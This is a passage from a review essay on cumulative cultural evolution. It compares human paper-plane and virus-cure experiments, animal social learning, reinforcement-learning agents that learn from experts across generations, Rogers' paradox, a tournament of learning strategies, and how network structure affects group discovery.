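Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite. They asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Over eight generations, each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation, then built one plane. Students shown several planes had to look at all of them, with the same average time for each plane. Other students worked alone, each building eight planes in a row.

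| Condition | Change in flight distance, first to eighth round |
|---|---|
| Alone, eight planes each | +1.38 m |
| One model | +1.21 m |
| Two models | +0.22 m |
| Four models | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had more to learn from. In the first generation, the best of four planes flew further than the best of two, as Henrich's model predicts, and the planes also varied more. Students in every condition tended to copy the better planes more closely. But when judges compared photographs, they found that copies were less faithful when students had more planes to learn from. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded students' working memory, though mixing ideas from several planes could also have made the copies less exact.

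In terms of Henrich's formula, adding teachers can increase the copying loss α as well as N. Going from two teachers to four adds only 0.69β to the growth in skill, so a fairly small rise in α can cancel the gain. The experiments by Derex and by Muthukrishna and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people ignore everyone but the best performer.

A lone student built eight planes, as did a chain with one model per generation, in which eight people built one plane each. Sharing therefore gave no clear advantage for the same number of planes. Fay and colleagues advise caution here because the lone students had far more practice than anyone in the chains. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) describes how to measure two kinds of loss separately. Comparing people who return for four sessions with chains of four people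 who attend one session each shows how much a chain loses by teaching newcomers. Comparing those chains with groups working side by side shows how much groups lose by duplicating work.

Laboratory tasks also have to be short. Most people could learn to make a good paper plane alone in an afternoon, so eight generations of improvement still produce something one person could have worked out. These experiments show how copying preserves or loses a skill, but few come close to the accumulation of knowledge that produced antibiotics.

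### Social groups, diet and brains

Evans and colleagues' claim that primate intelligence rose with group size is a version of the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to deal with complicated social lives. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which species with larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning.

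DeCasien, Williams and Higham challenged the social brain hypothesis in 2017 with data on more than 140 primate species. Diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life. Fruit-eating species had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eating species of the same body weight. Fruit supplies more energy than leaves, and finding it takes more memory and planning, since fruit trees are scattered and their fruit ripens at different times.

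Defenders of the social explanation reply that DeCasien and colleagues measured whole brains, while the earlier evidence was mainly about the neocortex. They also argue that diet may explain how a species gets enough energy for a large brain, not why it needs one. Group size is a crude measure of social life, since a large herd can have simple relationships. The cultural brain hypothesis of Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues is compatible with both findings, because knowledge about food is among the most useful things an animal can learn from others.

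The dispute is unresolved, and even an undisputed correlation among living species would not prove a cause. Evans and colleagues are therefore too confident about this step in their argument. Their claims about writing, law and bureaucracy don't depend on it.

### Pigeons, bees and chimpanzees

Some animals learn or improve behaviors through others in ways they do not manage alone. In 2017, Sasaki and Biro released homing pigeons in pairs, replacing the more experienced bird with a newcomer after a set number of flights, for five generations. The routes became more direct, and the last generations flew more efficiently than single birds or pairs whose members never changed. A newcomer that doesn't know the established route can help its partner break a bad habit, much as in Cook's experiment with sequences of digits. The pigeons' progress has a limit, because no route is shorter than a straight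 line home.

Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box containing sugar water, which they could reach only by moving one tab out of the way and then pushing another. Bees given the box for up to 24 days never solved it alone. The researchers had to train demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without that extra reward.

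Chimpanzees can also learn from others a skill they fail to invent themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups for three months, and no chimpanzee solved it. After the researchers taught one animal in each group, 14 others learned the skill.

These results weaken the claim that cumulative culture needs near-human intelligence. Bees have tiny brains but can learn socially what they fail to invent. In both puzzle-box studies, however, people supplied the invention, and the animals passed it on without building on it. The pigeons did improve over generations, but only at a task with one best answer. No animal has combined invention and transmission over many steps as people have, so even good copying seems to accumulate little unless some learners can also make discoveries.

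### From people to artificial agents

An AI agent can copy a file of instructions without error, which makes α zero in Henrich's formula. The threshold N* then falls to about 0.56, less than one learner, so a tiny population would not lose the skill the way small human societies may have.

But if every copy is identical, β is also zero and the formula gives no change, so agents keep what they have without improving it. Progress needs learners who try different things. A thousand copies of one model may try nearly the same thing, in which case an extra copy adds much less than an extra person would. Copying alone also need not make a population more successful on average, a result known as Rogers' paradox. Agents that learn from another's behaviour or a short summary, rather than an exact file, again face copying losses.

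The experiments with people also depended on knowing whose work was best. Players in Derex's game saw scores, and a paper plane's flight is easy to measure. AI agents often lack such scores outside code and mathematics, and the language models that Yu and colleagues tested were unreliable judges. If agents can't recognise the best work, a larger population gives them more options without a reliable way to choose among them. It might also cause the overload that Fay and colleagues suspected, since language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts.

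Researchers cannot double the brain size of half the people in a study and compare the effect with doubling the population. Henrich had to hold mental ability constant, and the laboratory studies compared groups of ordinary students. Researchers can make this comparison with artificial agents because they can change the agents' ability, numbers and contact with one another separately.

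## Cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning agents

If social learning matters as much for machines as its supporters think, agents that learn from one another should outperform a single agent with the same total experience. Most tests of this use reinforcement learning to train a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that picks the next action from what the agent sees and remembers.

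Developers can pass on a skill directly through imitation learning, in which they record an expert's actions and train a network to reproduce them. But they have to choose the expert and collect the recordings, and the network performs poorly in situations the recordings don't cover. Researchers who study social learning instead put a learner in the same environment as a more skilled agent and leave it to discover that the other agent is worth watching.

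### Following an agent that knows the way

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Borsa, Munos and colleagues placed two simulated agents in a pair of rooms. In each episode, or attempt at the task, the goal was in one of the eight corners. The teacher knew which corner and went straight to it. The learner earned a reward only for reaching the goal, not for copying the teacher or staying near it.

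In experiments by Borsa and colleagues, a teacher made no difference to the learner's final performance if the learner could see the goal. If it couldn't, its best plan on its own was to visit all eight corners, and learners that shared the rooms with a teacher did much better. In a harder version, the learner saw only its immediate surroundings, and it learned to look for the teacher, get as close as possible and follow. When the researchers moved it to a building with nine rooms, it followed the teacher to goals it had never seen, without further training.

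However, the agent had learned only to follow the teacher. Without the teacher, it stayed in its starting room and waited. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher for a quarter of the time during training, then half, then three-quarters, and finally all of it. The agent could then find the goals alone.

In these experiments, the teacher knew something that the learner could not see, so the learner gained information about where to go more than it gained a skill.

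### Learning a skill without a reward for copying

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) used experts that saw no more than the novices did but were better at the task. In its game, Goal Cycle, an agent on a 13-by-13 grid must keep visiting three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. The first tile it reaches always earns 1 point, each correct tile after that earns another, and each mistake loses 1.5. Three tiles have only two possible cycles, so an agent can find the right one with at most one mistake. An agent that moves at random loses more than it gains, and learns to stop after the first tile with a score of 1.

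Every lone agent ended up doing this, as did every agent that trained among experts with a standard method. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with the example of a locked door. Suppose a novice watches an expert use a key to open a door but earns no reward in that episode. The standard method scales each adjustment to the network by the reward that followed, so the network doesn't change and the novice learns nothing from what it saw.

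The solution was to also train the network to predict what it would see next. When an expert does something unexpected, this prediction is wrong, and the error changes the network even if the novice earns no reward. With this training, novices learned the game and beat the experts in most runs, though they failed completely in a few. The successful novices waited while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, then followed that expert. When the experts were imperfect, novices beat them in only one run in five, but still did better than lone agents.

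The habit of learning from others also carried over to new tasks. Ndousse and colleagues tested the novices with new experts on a version with four tiles, which allows six cycles, and in two larger worlds with walls. The novices did better than agents trained alone or by imitation, and the imitation-trained agents did worse than the experts they had copied.

As in Borsa's experiments, the novices came to depend on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent relied on them so heavily that it stopped exploring when it was alone. Ndousse and colleagues changed its training so that it was alone in 75% of episodes, and it then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

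This is good evidence that a learner can pick up from others a skill that it fails to find alone, but the comparison leaves out the training the experts needed. Ndousse and colleagues trained the experts by starting with small penalties for mistakes and raising them gradually, so a lone learner could master the game if it practised in the right sequence. The result also depends on the penalty for mistakes, because agents did not come to rely on others when Ndousse and colleagues removed it.

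*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026), a review that covers this line of work, describes social learning as "a particular manifestation of generic learning dynamics in social settings" rather than a separate faculty. Borsa's results fit that description well, but Ndousse's fit it less well because ordinary learning was not enough until the researchers added a task that made the network attend to other agents.

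### Remembering a demonstration

The agents of Borsa and Ndousse could not watch a demonstration and then continue alone in the same episode after the demonstrator left. People do this routinely, such as when a colleague shows them how a printer works. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to do it in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

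Their game, GoalCycle3D, sets Goal Cycle in a three-dimensional landscape with hills and obstacles. Coloured spheres replace the tiles, and the agent may visit them in the hidden order or its reverse. With n spheres there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, two of which are correct, so a random choice is correct one time in three with four spheres and one time in 12 with five. The landscape, the positions and the order change from episode to episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route in training and has to find the order each time.

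Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the ingredients of their training one at a time to see which of them mattered.

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps what the agent saw earlier in the episode | No score |
| Expert | A scripted bot that knows the correct order | No score, because the agent learns to avoid the spheres |
| Expert dropout | Makes the bot vanish and return at random | The agent follows the bot but cannot continue alone |
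| Attention loss | Trains the network to predict where the other player is | No score, because the agent treats the bot as background |
| Automatic difficulty | Widens the range of landscapes and games as the agent improves | Much less learning from the expert in complex worlds |

To measure how much an agent gained from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues defined a cultural transmission score:

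CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, leaves halfway through, or never appears. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. An agent that only follows matches the expert while it is there and scores nothing afterwards, so it gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers gets about 1.

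In a small, flat world with four spheres, this score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, and then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising, because the agent had learned to test orders for itself and ran the correct cycle more efficiently than the bot did. Agents that trained without an expert never developed this behaviour, so the demonstrations' most lasting effect was to make the learner good at working alone. The score therefore doesn't measure ability, since an agent that no longer needs help gets 0. The automatic difficulty setting prevented this fall by making the tasks harder, which kept the score between 0.75 and 0.85 during training.

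The agents had trained only with bots, but Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested them with a human demonstrator. A team member who knew the correct orders played tasks that the agents had not met in training, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements as the expert. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), gives a final transmission score of 0.85 on the tasks with four spheres in open terrain, and lower scores with five. The agents kept performing well for several 900-step rounds after the demonstrator had gone, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps.

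In 1,000 trials where the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. The agent also copied the bot when it demonstrated a wrong order, and kept repeating that order after the bot had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with nearly perfect experts, which gave the agent no reason to doubt them.

In the experiments, knowledge passed only once, from an expert that already knew the answer to a single agent. No agent improved on what it had learned and passed the result to another, and Bhoopchand and colleagues left training over generations to future work. They also used only one human demonstrator, and they could not tell whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only the path it had followed.

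### One long life or several short ones

Cook and colleagues took the next step in 2024. Their team included Leibo, and also Edward Hughes, who had worked on GoalCycle3D. They count cultural accumulation as successful only if it satisfies this inequality:

R_T(π_G, M | f(π_(G−1) | …, π_1)) > R_(G·T)(π_1, M)

R is the reward an agent collects in M, a set of test environments. The agent on the left, π_G, belongs to generation G and has had T steps of experience. The function f represents what it got from earlier agents, each of which learned in the presence of its own predecessor. The agent on the right is from the first generation and keeps learning alone for G × T steps. With five generations of 100,000 steps each, the inequality holds if the fifth agent collects more reward after its own 100,000 steps than a lone agent does after 500,000.

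The faster of Cook and colleagues' two versions, which they call accumulation in context, needs a training stage before the generations begin. Each episode is divided into several trials at the same task, which the agent shares with a demonstrator that knows the answer. With four trials, the demonstrator is visible all the time in the first, two-thirds of the time in the second, one-third in the third and never in the last, so the agent has to learn from it and then manage alone. They also corrupt the information the demonstrator receives, so it makes mistakes and the agent has a reason to explore for itself.

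After this training, the weights stay fixed. The generations then proceed on tasks that the agents have not seen before:

1. The agents of the first generation attempt the task, with nobody skilled to watch.
2. Cook and colleagues save what each agent has in memory at the start of its last trial, and pick the agent that does best in that trial.
3. That agent becomes the model for a new generation. Its memory goes back to the saved state at the start of every trial, so it keeps repeating its best attempt.
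4. The new agents start with empty memories and see the model on the same schedule as in training. The one that does best in the last trial becomes the next model.

In the slower version, accumulation in weights, each generation lasts for a full training run of T steps, and each new agent starts with random weights. The chance of seeing an agent from the previous generation, whose weights are frozen, falls steadily from 1 at the start of training to 0 at the end. The new agent can observe its predecessor's behaviour but not its weights, and it earns rewards only for doing the task, never for copying. When training ends, it becomes an example for the next generation to learn from.

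### Three tasks

Cook and colleagues tried both versions on three small tasks. In Memory Sequence, an agent must recite a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. In Goal Sequence, it must visit goals in a hidden order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only the nine cells in front of it. The third is a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which the agent looks for a short route through a set of cities without seeing all their positions.

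| Task | Accumulation in context | Accumulation in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Beat lone learners, and also the flawed demonstrators from training | The second generation beat a lone run five generations long |
| Goal Sequence | Clearly beat lone learners | Beat a lone run as long as four rounds of accumulation |
| Travelling salesperson | Kept improving well beyond a lone learner with one generation's experience | Beat a lone run five generations long after two generations, then improved little |

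Agents on Goal Sequence usually did slightly worse in their last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone, so they still depended somewhat on their predecessors. The entry for in-context accumulation on the travelling salesperson problem is weaker than the others because it doesn't satisfy the equal-experience test. Lone agents trained on longer episodes made no meaningful progress, so Cook and colleagues could compare the generations only with a learner that had a single generation's experience.

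### Why newcomers overtook the long run

The result on Memory Sequence is surprising because the second-generation agent and its predecessor together had less than half the experience of the lone agent. Cook and colleagues think the lone learners suffered from primacy bias, in which networks fit their early experience so closely that they learn less from later experience. A new agent starts with fresh weights and sees a decent performance from its first step, so it can explore from a better starting point.

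They tested this explanation by resetting the last two layers of the policy network during training, a known remedy for primacy bias. Resetting helped agents that learned alone, which suggests that part of a new generation's advantage comes from forgetting. But agents that combined resetting with accumulation did better than agents that used either alone, so watching a predecessor had a benefit beyond forgetting.

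Primacy bias may matter for much larger systems too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that language models have a similar problem during reinforcement learning. They explore hard or rare cases too little because their earlier learning favours common ones.

The accuracy of the demonstrator in the preparatory training also affected the results. On Memory Sequence, the generations did worse if their training had used a demonstrator that was too accurate, whereas in imitation learning better demonstrations produce better copies. Agents that had watched an almost perfect demonstrator relied on it and explored too little, so they could not improve on the imperfect predecessors they later learned from. If the demonstrator was too random, the agents never learned to use other agents at all. Goal Sequence needed a more accurate demonstrator, though still an imperfect one, probably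 because an agent there has to find and follow another agent before it can learn from it.

The wrong routes in GoalCycle3D seem to be a result of the same problem, since those agents had also trained with highly reliable experts.

### What the equal-experience test leaves out

Cook and colleagues' inequality is a stricter test than most published comparisons between groups and single agents, but it counts only one agent's experience per generation. Each generation had three to eight agents learning in parallel. On Memory Sequence with accumulation in weights, each generation had five agents that each trained for 100,000 steps, so two generations used a million steps in total, while the lone run used 500,000. A fairer comparison would train several lone agents and choose the best one at the end.

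The lone learners were also weak compared with a simple program. In the same version of Memory Sequence, the sequence never changes and the agent learns after each guess whether it was right. A program could guess 0 for every position in the first episode, 1 in the second, and so on, and it would know the whole sequence after ten episodes, or 240 guesses. The experiment therefore shows that generations of agents can make up for the faults of one common learning method, but not that individual learning had reached its limit. Because one simple program can work out the whole sequence, the result also isn't cumulative culture in the strict sense.

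In the fast version, the accumulating agents had a further advantage because they had trained with a demonstrator that knew the answers. The standard method Cook and colleagues used for the lone learners has no demonstrator.

On Goal Sequence, Cook and colleagues chose the best member of each generation themselves, whereas people and animals usually have to use signs such as success or prestige to work out whom to copy. On Memory Sequence, the new agents could watch the whole previous generation. In the fast version, the older agents appeared in order of performance, which gave the newcomers a strong hint. In the slow version, the order gave a new network no information, so the agents had to learn which predecessors to imitate. This makes the slow version of Memory Sequence the best evidence that agents can choose good agents to imitate without help.

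The tasks were small enough to run on a few chips, most in under 20 minutes. They also left limited room for improvement, since no agent can improve on a complete sequence of 24 digits, and gains on the travelling salesperson problem had nearly stopped after two generations. The experiments show that accumulation can happen in reinforcement learning, but they give little evidence of how far it could go.

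### A larger world

The next question is whether these methods still work in a world with more to learn. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested this with a game similar to Minecraft. Agents collect materials, make tools, find food and fight off monsters, and they earn a reward for each of 22 achievements. Some achievements depend on others, so an agent needs wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe. Ye and colleagues trained a new agent alongside expert agents for 100 million steps, with and without Ndousse's extra prediction task. (Jaques had also worked on Ndousse's experiments.)

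| Condition | Average achievements |
|---|---|
| Experts present but invisible | 15.44 |
| Experts visible | 14.44 |
| Experts visible, with the prediction task | 15.44 |
| Experts visible for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |
| Experts visible for the first 50 steps, with the prediction task | 15.12 |
| The experts themselves | 15.84 |

On Bhoopchand's measure, transmission scores were −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, both indistinguishable from zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not let agents learn from one another in this game.

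However, the test was unlikely to give any other result, because the experts scored only 0.4 achievements more than the agents that couldn't see them, well within the variation between runs. Even an agent that learned everything the experts knew would have had a transmission score of only about 0.025. A clearer test would need experts that were far ahead of the other agents. Such experts are possible, since Ye and colleagues report that a single learner trained for a billion steps can complete about 90% of the achievements in the original one-player game.

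Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to agents drifting apart as training went on, since an agent can't learn from others it can't see. When the researchers rewarded the agents for staying close together, the agents followed one another but completed fewer achievements, because they explored less and collected fewer resources. In Borsa's rooms, following the teacher led straight to the reward. But in a large world where each agent has its own needs, following another agent takes time away from exploring and collecting resources, so it helps only if the learner can pick up skills quickly.

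The agents did benefit from what others built. Groups of four scored about the same in total as single agents, but they were more likely to reach harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance. A table saves its user several steps, but the user doesn't learn how to build one, so the agents could go further without any skill passing between them.

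Social learning continues to work in simpler settings. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated agents searching for rewards in a space whose layout could change. Agents that watched an expert learned how the environment worked and which parts of it were valuable, which helped them in new conditions. They relied on simple social cues and did not reason about what the expert wanted. Jha and colleagues had ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A hand-written program that could decide to look at another agent's latest choice earned about 26 points more over 100 rounds than a similar program working alone, mainly because it found the good options sooner. The lone program had nearly caught up by the end. Three language models in the same environment got no clear benefit from seeing what others chose.

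### Farming and free riders

When agents share resources as well as information, a larger group can be worse at discovering something new. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a landscape with a nutritious but rare crop, a weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that is easy to gather but worth little. Agents could carry water and seeds and pull up plants, and each learned only from its own rewards.

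Groups of four agents invented farming, but only if wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to distant rewards. They removed weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and moved around much less than before. Once farming was established, they continued even when wild food became plentiful again.

Farming did not emerge in groups of more than about five, or about ten if the agents kept their positions between episodes. Agents could eat crops that others had tended, so tending them was no longer worthwhile. Shared fisheries have the same problem, and here it kept larger groups from discovering something that smaller groups found easily.

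Hamon and colleagues then let successful agents reproduce. Each newcomer started with an exact copy of its parent's policy, and agents with very low rewards disappeared. Farming now survived as the population grew to 32, the maximum the simulation allowed, and the crop became far more abundant. Cheats could reproduce on the same terms as farmers, so the rules did not favour farming directly.

Hamon and colleagues call this social learning, but no agent learns by watching another. Copying a successful agent's network is closer to natural selection, and to the way developers copy a trained model. The experiment did not compare the population with a single agent that had the same total experience. It does show that a group can keep a discovery through inheritance even when the group is too large to have made it. This benefit differs from the faster learning that Cook and colleagues measured.

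### When the message is too narrow

Agents can pass on what they have learned through written advice, as well as through demonstrations and copied networks. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested this in ten video games. Each agent had two lives in a game and then wrote advice for the next agent, for ten generations. Scores rose over the generations in every game that the first agents had not already mastered.

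In two of the games, however, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One was a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the level impossible, so even a player that knew the right rules often failed. The advice also caused setbacks when there was more than one good strategy, because a message could describe only one of them and the agents who read it were less likely to try the others.

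## When copying speeds discovery and when it slows it

The setbacks from written advice in the video games are one example of a wider problem with copying. Copying saves the copier effort, but it adds nothing to what the group knows and can stop the copier from looking further. Whether a group gains overall depends partly on how many of its members still explore for themselves.

### Rogers' paradox

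Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal called the snerdwump that lives in a changing environment. Some learn alone, for instance by tasting unfamiliar foods. Others copy a member of the previous generation. Each animal inherits its way of learning, and animals that do better have more offspring.

Suppose correct behaviour is worth 1 and finding it alone costs 0.4, so individual learners always net 0.6. Copying costs nothing. In each generation there is a 20% chance that the environment changes, which makes the old behaviour worthless. The first copier in a population of individual learners copies someone who was right a generation ago, so it averages 0.8. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. But the more copiers there are, the more often they copy one another, and the older their information gets. If copiers make up a fraction p of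 the population and the environment changes with probability u, then

copier's average payoff = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

| Share of copiers | Average payoff of a copier | Average payoff of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Copiers stop spreading when they make up 62.5% of the population, because their average payoff is then 0.6, the same as that of agents that learn for themselves. The population is no better off than if nobody had copied, which is Rogers' paradox. If the environment changes half as often, the share of copiers rises to 83%, but the average payoff is still 0.6.

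Performance varied widely around that average. In simulations of the model described in *Rogers' Paradox*, mixed populations sometimes did better than a population of individual learners, but fell far below it when a change in the environment left the copiers with outdated behaviour.

The population does best with a little under 40% copiers, when it averages about 0.64. Evolution pushes the share of copiers higher than this because each copier saves itself effort, while the information becomes staler for everyone who copies later. A developer running a group of AI agents can avoid the problem by deciding how many of them must explore. Agents with different owners are more like the snerdwumps, since each owner saves money by letting other owners' agents explore.

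Rogers argued that if human culture does benefit people, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

It leaves out that an animal can both copy and learn alone. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added a learner that copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour doesn't work.

With the same numbers, a population of these critical learners starts each generation by copying people who were all correct. The copied behaviour still works 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, they notice the failure and find the new answer, which lowers their payoff by 0.4. Their average payoff is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 0.6 for individual learners. A single critical learner born into Rogers' mixed population would average 0.84, so this way of learning would also spread.

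The advantage is larger when learning alone is unreliable. Suppose a lone attempt still lowers the payoff by 0.4 but succeeds only half the time. Individual learners then average a payoff of 0.1. In a population of critical learners, correct behaviour accumulates because those who copy it keep it, and some of those who copy a mistake correct it. The formulas in *The evolution of social learning*, a tutorial on these models, imply that about 83% of the population ends up correct, with an average payoff of 0.7. If the learners instead tried alone first and copied only after failing, just as many would be correct, but their average payoff would be only 0.43 because they would all lose 0.4 on a lone attempt.

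These examples assume that checking has no cost. In the first example, critical learning would still beat learning alone if each check cost up to 0.32, or 80% of the cost of finding the answer. According to Enquist and his co-authors, critical learning fails if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment changes very quickly, or if copying costs much more than learning alone.

AI agents can check copied work much faster in some tasks than in others. An agent can often run tests on copied code in seconds, but it may not find out for a year whether a copied business plan works. Sharing should therefore help most where agents can quickly discard what doesn't work.

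### A tournament of learning strategies

Rogers' animals had only two ways of learning. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports a computer tournament that tested a wider range. The tournament offered a first prize of €10,000 and attracted 104 entries, each a set of rules for when to copy and when to learn alone.

The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours with different payoffs. Most paid little and a few paid a lot, and any payoff could change at any time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

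- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random behaviour it didn't already know.
- Observe: see a behaviour that another agent was using, and roughly what it paid.
- Exploit: use a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff.

Agents earned payoffs only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in the rounds they spent learning. Agents that observed others could also misjudge the payoff or learn the wrong behaviour. Each agent had a one in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

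The winning strategy, discountmachine, almost never used Innovate, the move for individual learning, and neither did the runner-up. The organisers had expected the best strategies to mix copying with individual learning. When they changed discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. In contests between the two versions, the innovating one could establish itself only once the probability of payoffs changing reached 50% per round.

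Observe took as many turns as Innovate, and in 53% of first-stage Observe moves the agent learned nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying won because the other agents had already filtered the options. An agent that knows several behaviours uses the one it thinks has the highest payoff, so observers see only that one. With the tournament's kind of payoffs, if a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the best of two averages 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. When the organisers removed this filter in a modified simulation, copying did badly.

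Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information. If it had last seen a payoff w some i rounds ago, and it estimated that payoffs changed with probability p per round, it expected to receive

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i)

where m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. For example, if a behaviour paid 10 when the agent saw it 20 rounds ago, the average is 2 and p is 5%, the agent would now expect about 4.9. Successful strategies also spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped.

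The higher a strategy ranked in the tournament, the lower its agents' average payoff tended to be when everyone used it. Pure copiers did well among agents who explored, but a population of only pure copiers got new behaviour mainly from copying errors and could not keep its payoffs high without them. The tournament therefore explains why copying spreads, while supporting Rogers' warning that it can spread too far. However, agents could not recognise one another, so unlike people who seek out an expert, they could not choose whom to copy.

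### Fast and slow networks

A group can also reduce copying by limiting who sees whose work. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their agents worked on a problem in which many solutions look good until someone finds a much better one elsewhere. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution.

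When every agent could see every other, good solutions spread at once and the group improved quickly. But soon everyone had the same solution, and small changes could not improve it. When solutions could pass only from neighbour to neighbour, agents had time to develop different ones before the best one reached them. These groups were behind early on but ended up with better solutions.

Experiments with people have not always given the same result. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts concluded in 2012 that better-connected groups performed better. *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, a dissertation that tested the idea in an online data-science competition, describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

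Part of the explanation may be that connections affect facts and ideas differently. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, had networks of 16 people solve a complex problem. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also know one another, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that groups of agents should share measurements freely but interpret them separately for a while.

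### Partly connected groups

*Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports the best-known experiment in favour of limited contact. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to design a cure for a virus by combining six active ingredients. The best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries. Some groups could see everyone's results throughout. The other groups worked in three pairs, which swapped members twice (Momennejad, 2022, *Collective minds*).

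The fully connected groups never found the most complex cures. *The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports a 58% success rate for the partly connected groups. When everyone could see the first good discovery, everyone built on it, and nobody made the other discovery needed for the best cure. In the partly connected groups, separate pairs could make different discoveries and combine them when members swapped.

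The task rewarded this arrangement because the best answer required combining two lines of work, but some real inventions also require this. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which reused the screw press.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional contact. They use 32 medicinal plants, although no one person in the study knew them all. Models reviewed in the paper suggest that an intermediate amount of contact can be best, since too much makes everyone's solutions alike and too little keeps people from combining different solutions. The best network also depends on the task. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that decentralised networks suit groups solving a problem together, while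 centralised ones help with innovation and collective action.

### Reinforcement learners that share experience

Nisioti and colleagues tested these ideas on reinforcement-learning agents in a system called SAPIENS. Each of ten agents played its own copy of a game in which combining two elements, such as earth and water in the opening position, could produce a new one. Each new element earned a reward, and later elements earned more.

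Each agent trained a neural network on random samples from a store of its past experience. At the end of an episode, an agent could copy a random batch from its store into its neighbours' stores, and the neighbours then trained on it as if the experience were their own. Nisioti and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the agents, including a ring, a "small-world" network of clusters with a few long-distance links, a fully connected group, and a changing network in which agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited other pairs.

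The first of the three tasks had a single path, so an agent only had to keep going. The second had two paths with increasing rewards, but the highest reward required stopping partway along both and combining the results. The third had ten paths, only one of which led to the best outcome.

On the single path, all the sharing networks found the solution. A lone agent failed in 20% of runs, but the difference in success rate was not significant. The lone agent was also much slower, taking about 648,000 training steps on average, compared with 311,000 for the fully connected group, the slowest of the sharing networks.

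The second task separated the networks much more clearly.

| Arrangement | Runs in which at least one agent found the best solution |
|---|---|
| Pairs with visits | 65% |
| Small world | 30% |
| Ring | 20% |
| Ten actors feeding experience to one learner | 5% |
| Fully connected | 0% |
| Ten workers updating one shared network | 0% |

The second-to-last row shows the same failure that Derex and Boyd saw in students. Sharing with everyone gave each agent more varied experience but made the agents more alike, so the group had less variety. Adding agents made the fully connected groups worse and the partly connected groups better.

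On the third task, the pairs with visits did significantly better than every other arrangement. They found the best path after about 14 million steps, while the others ran out of training time.

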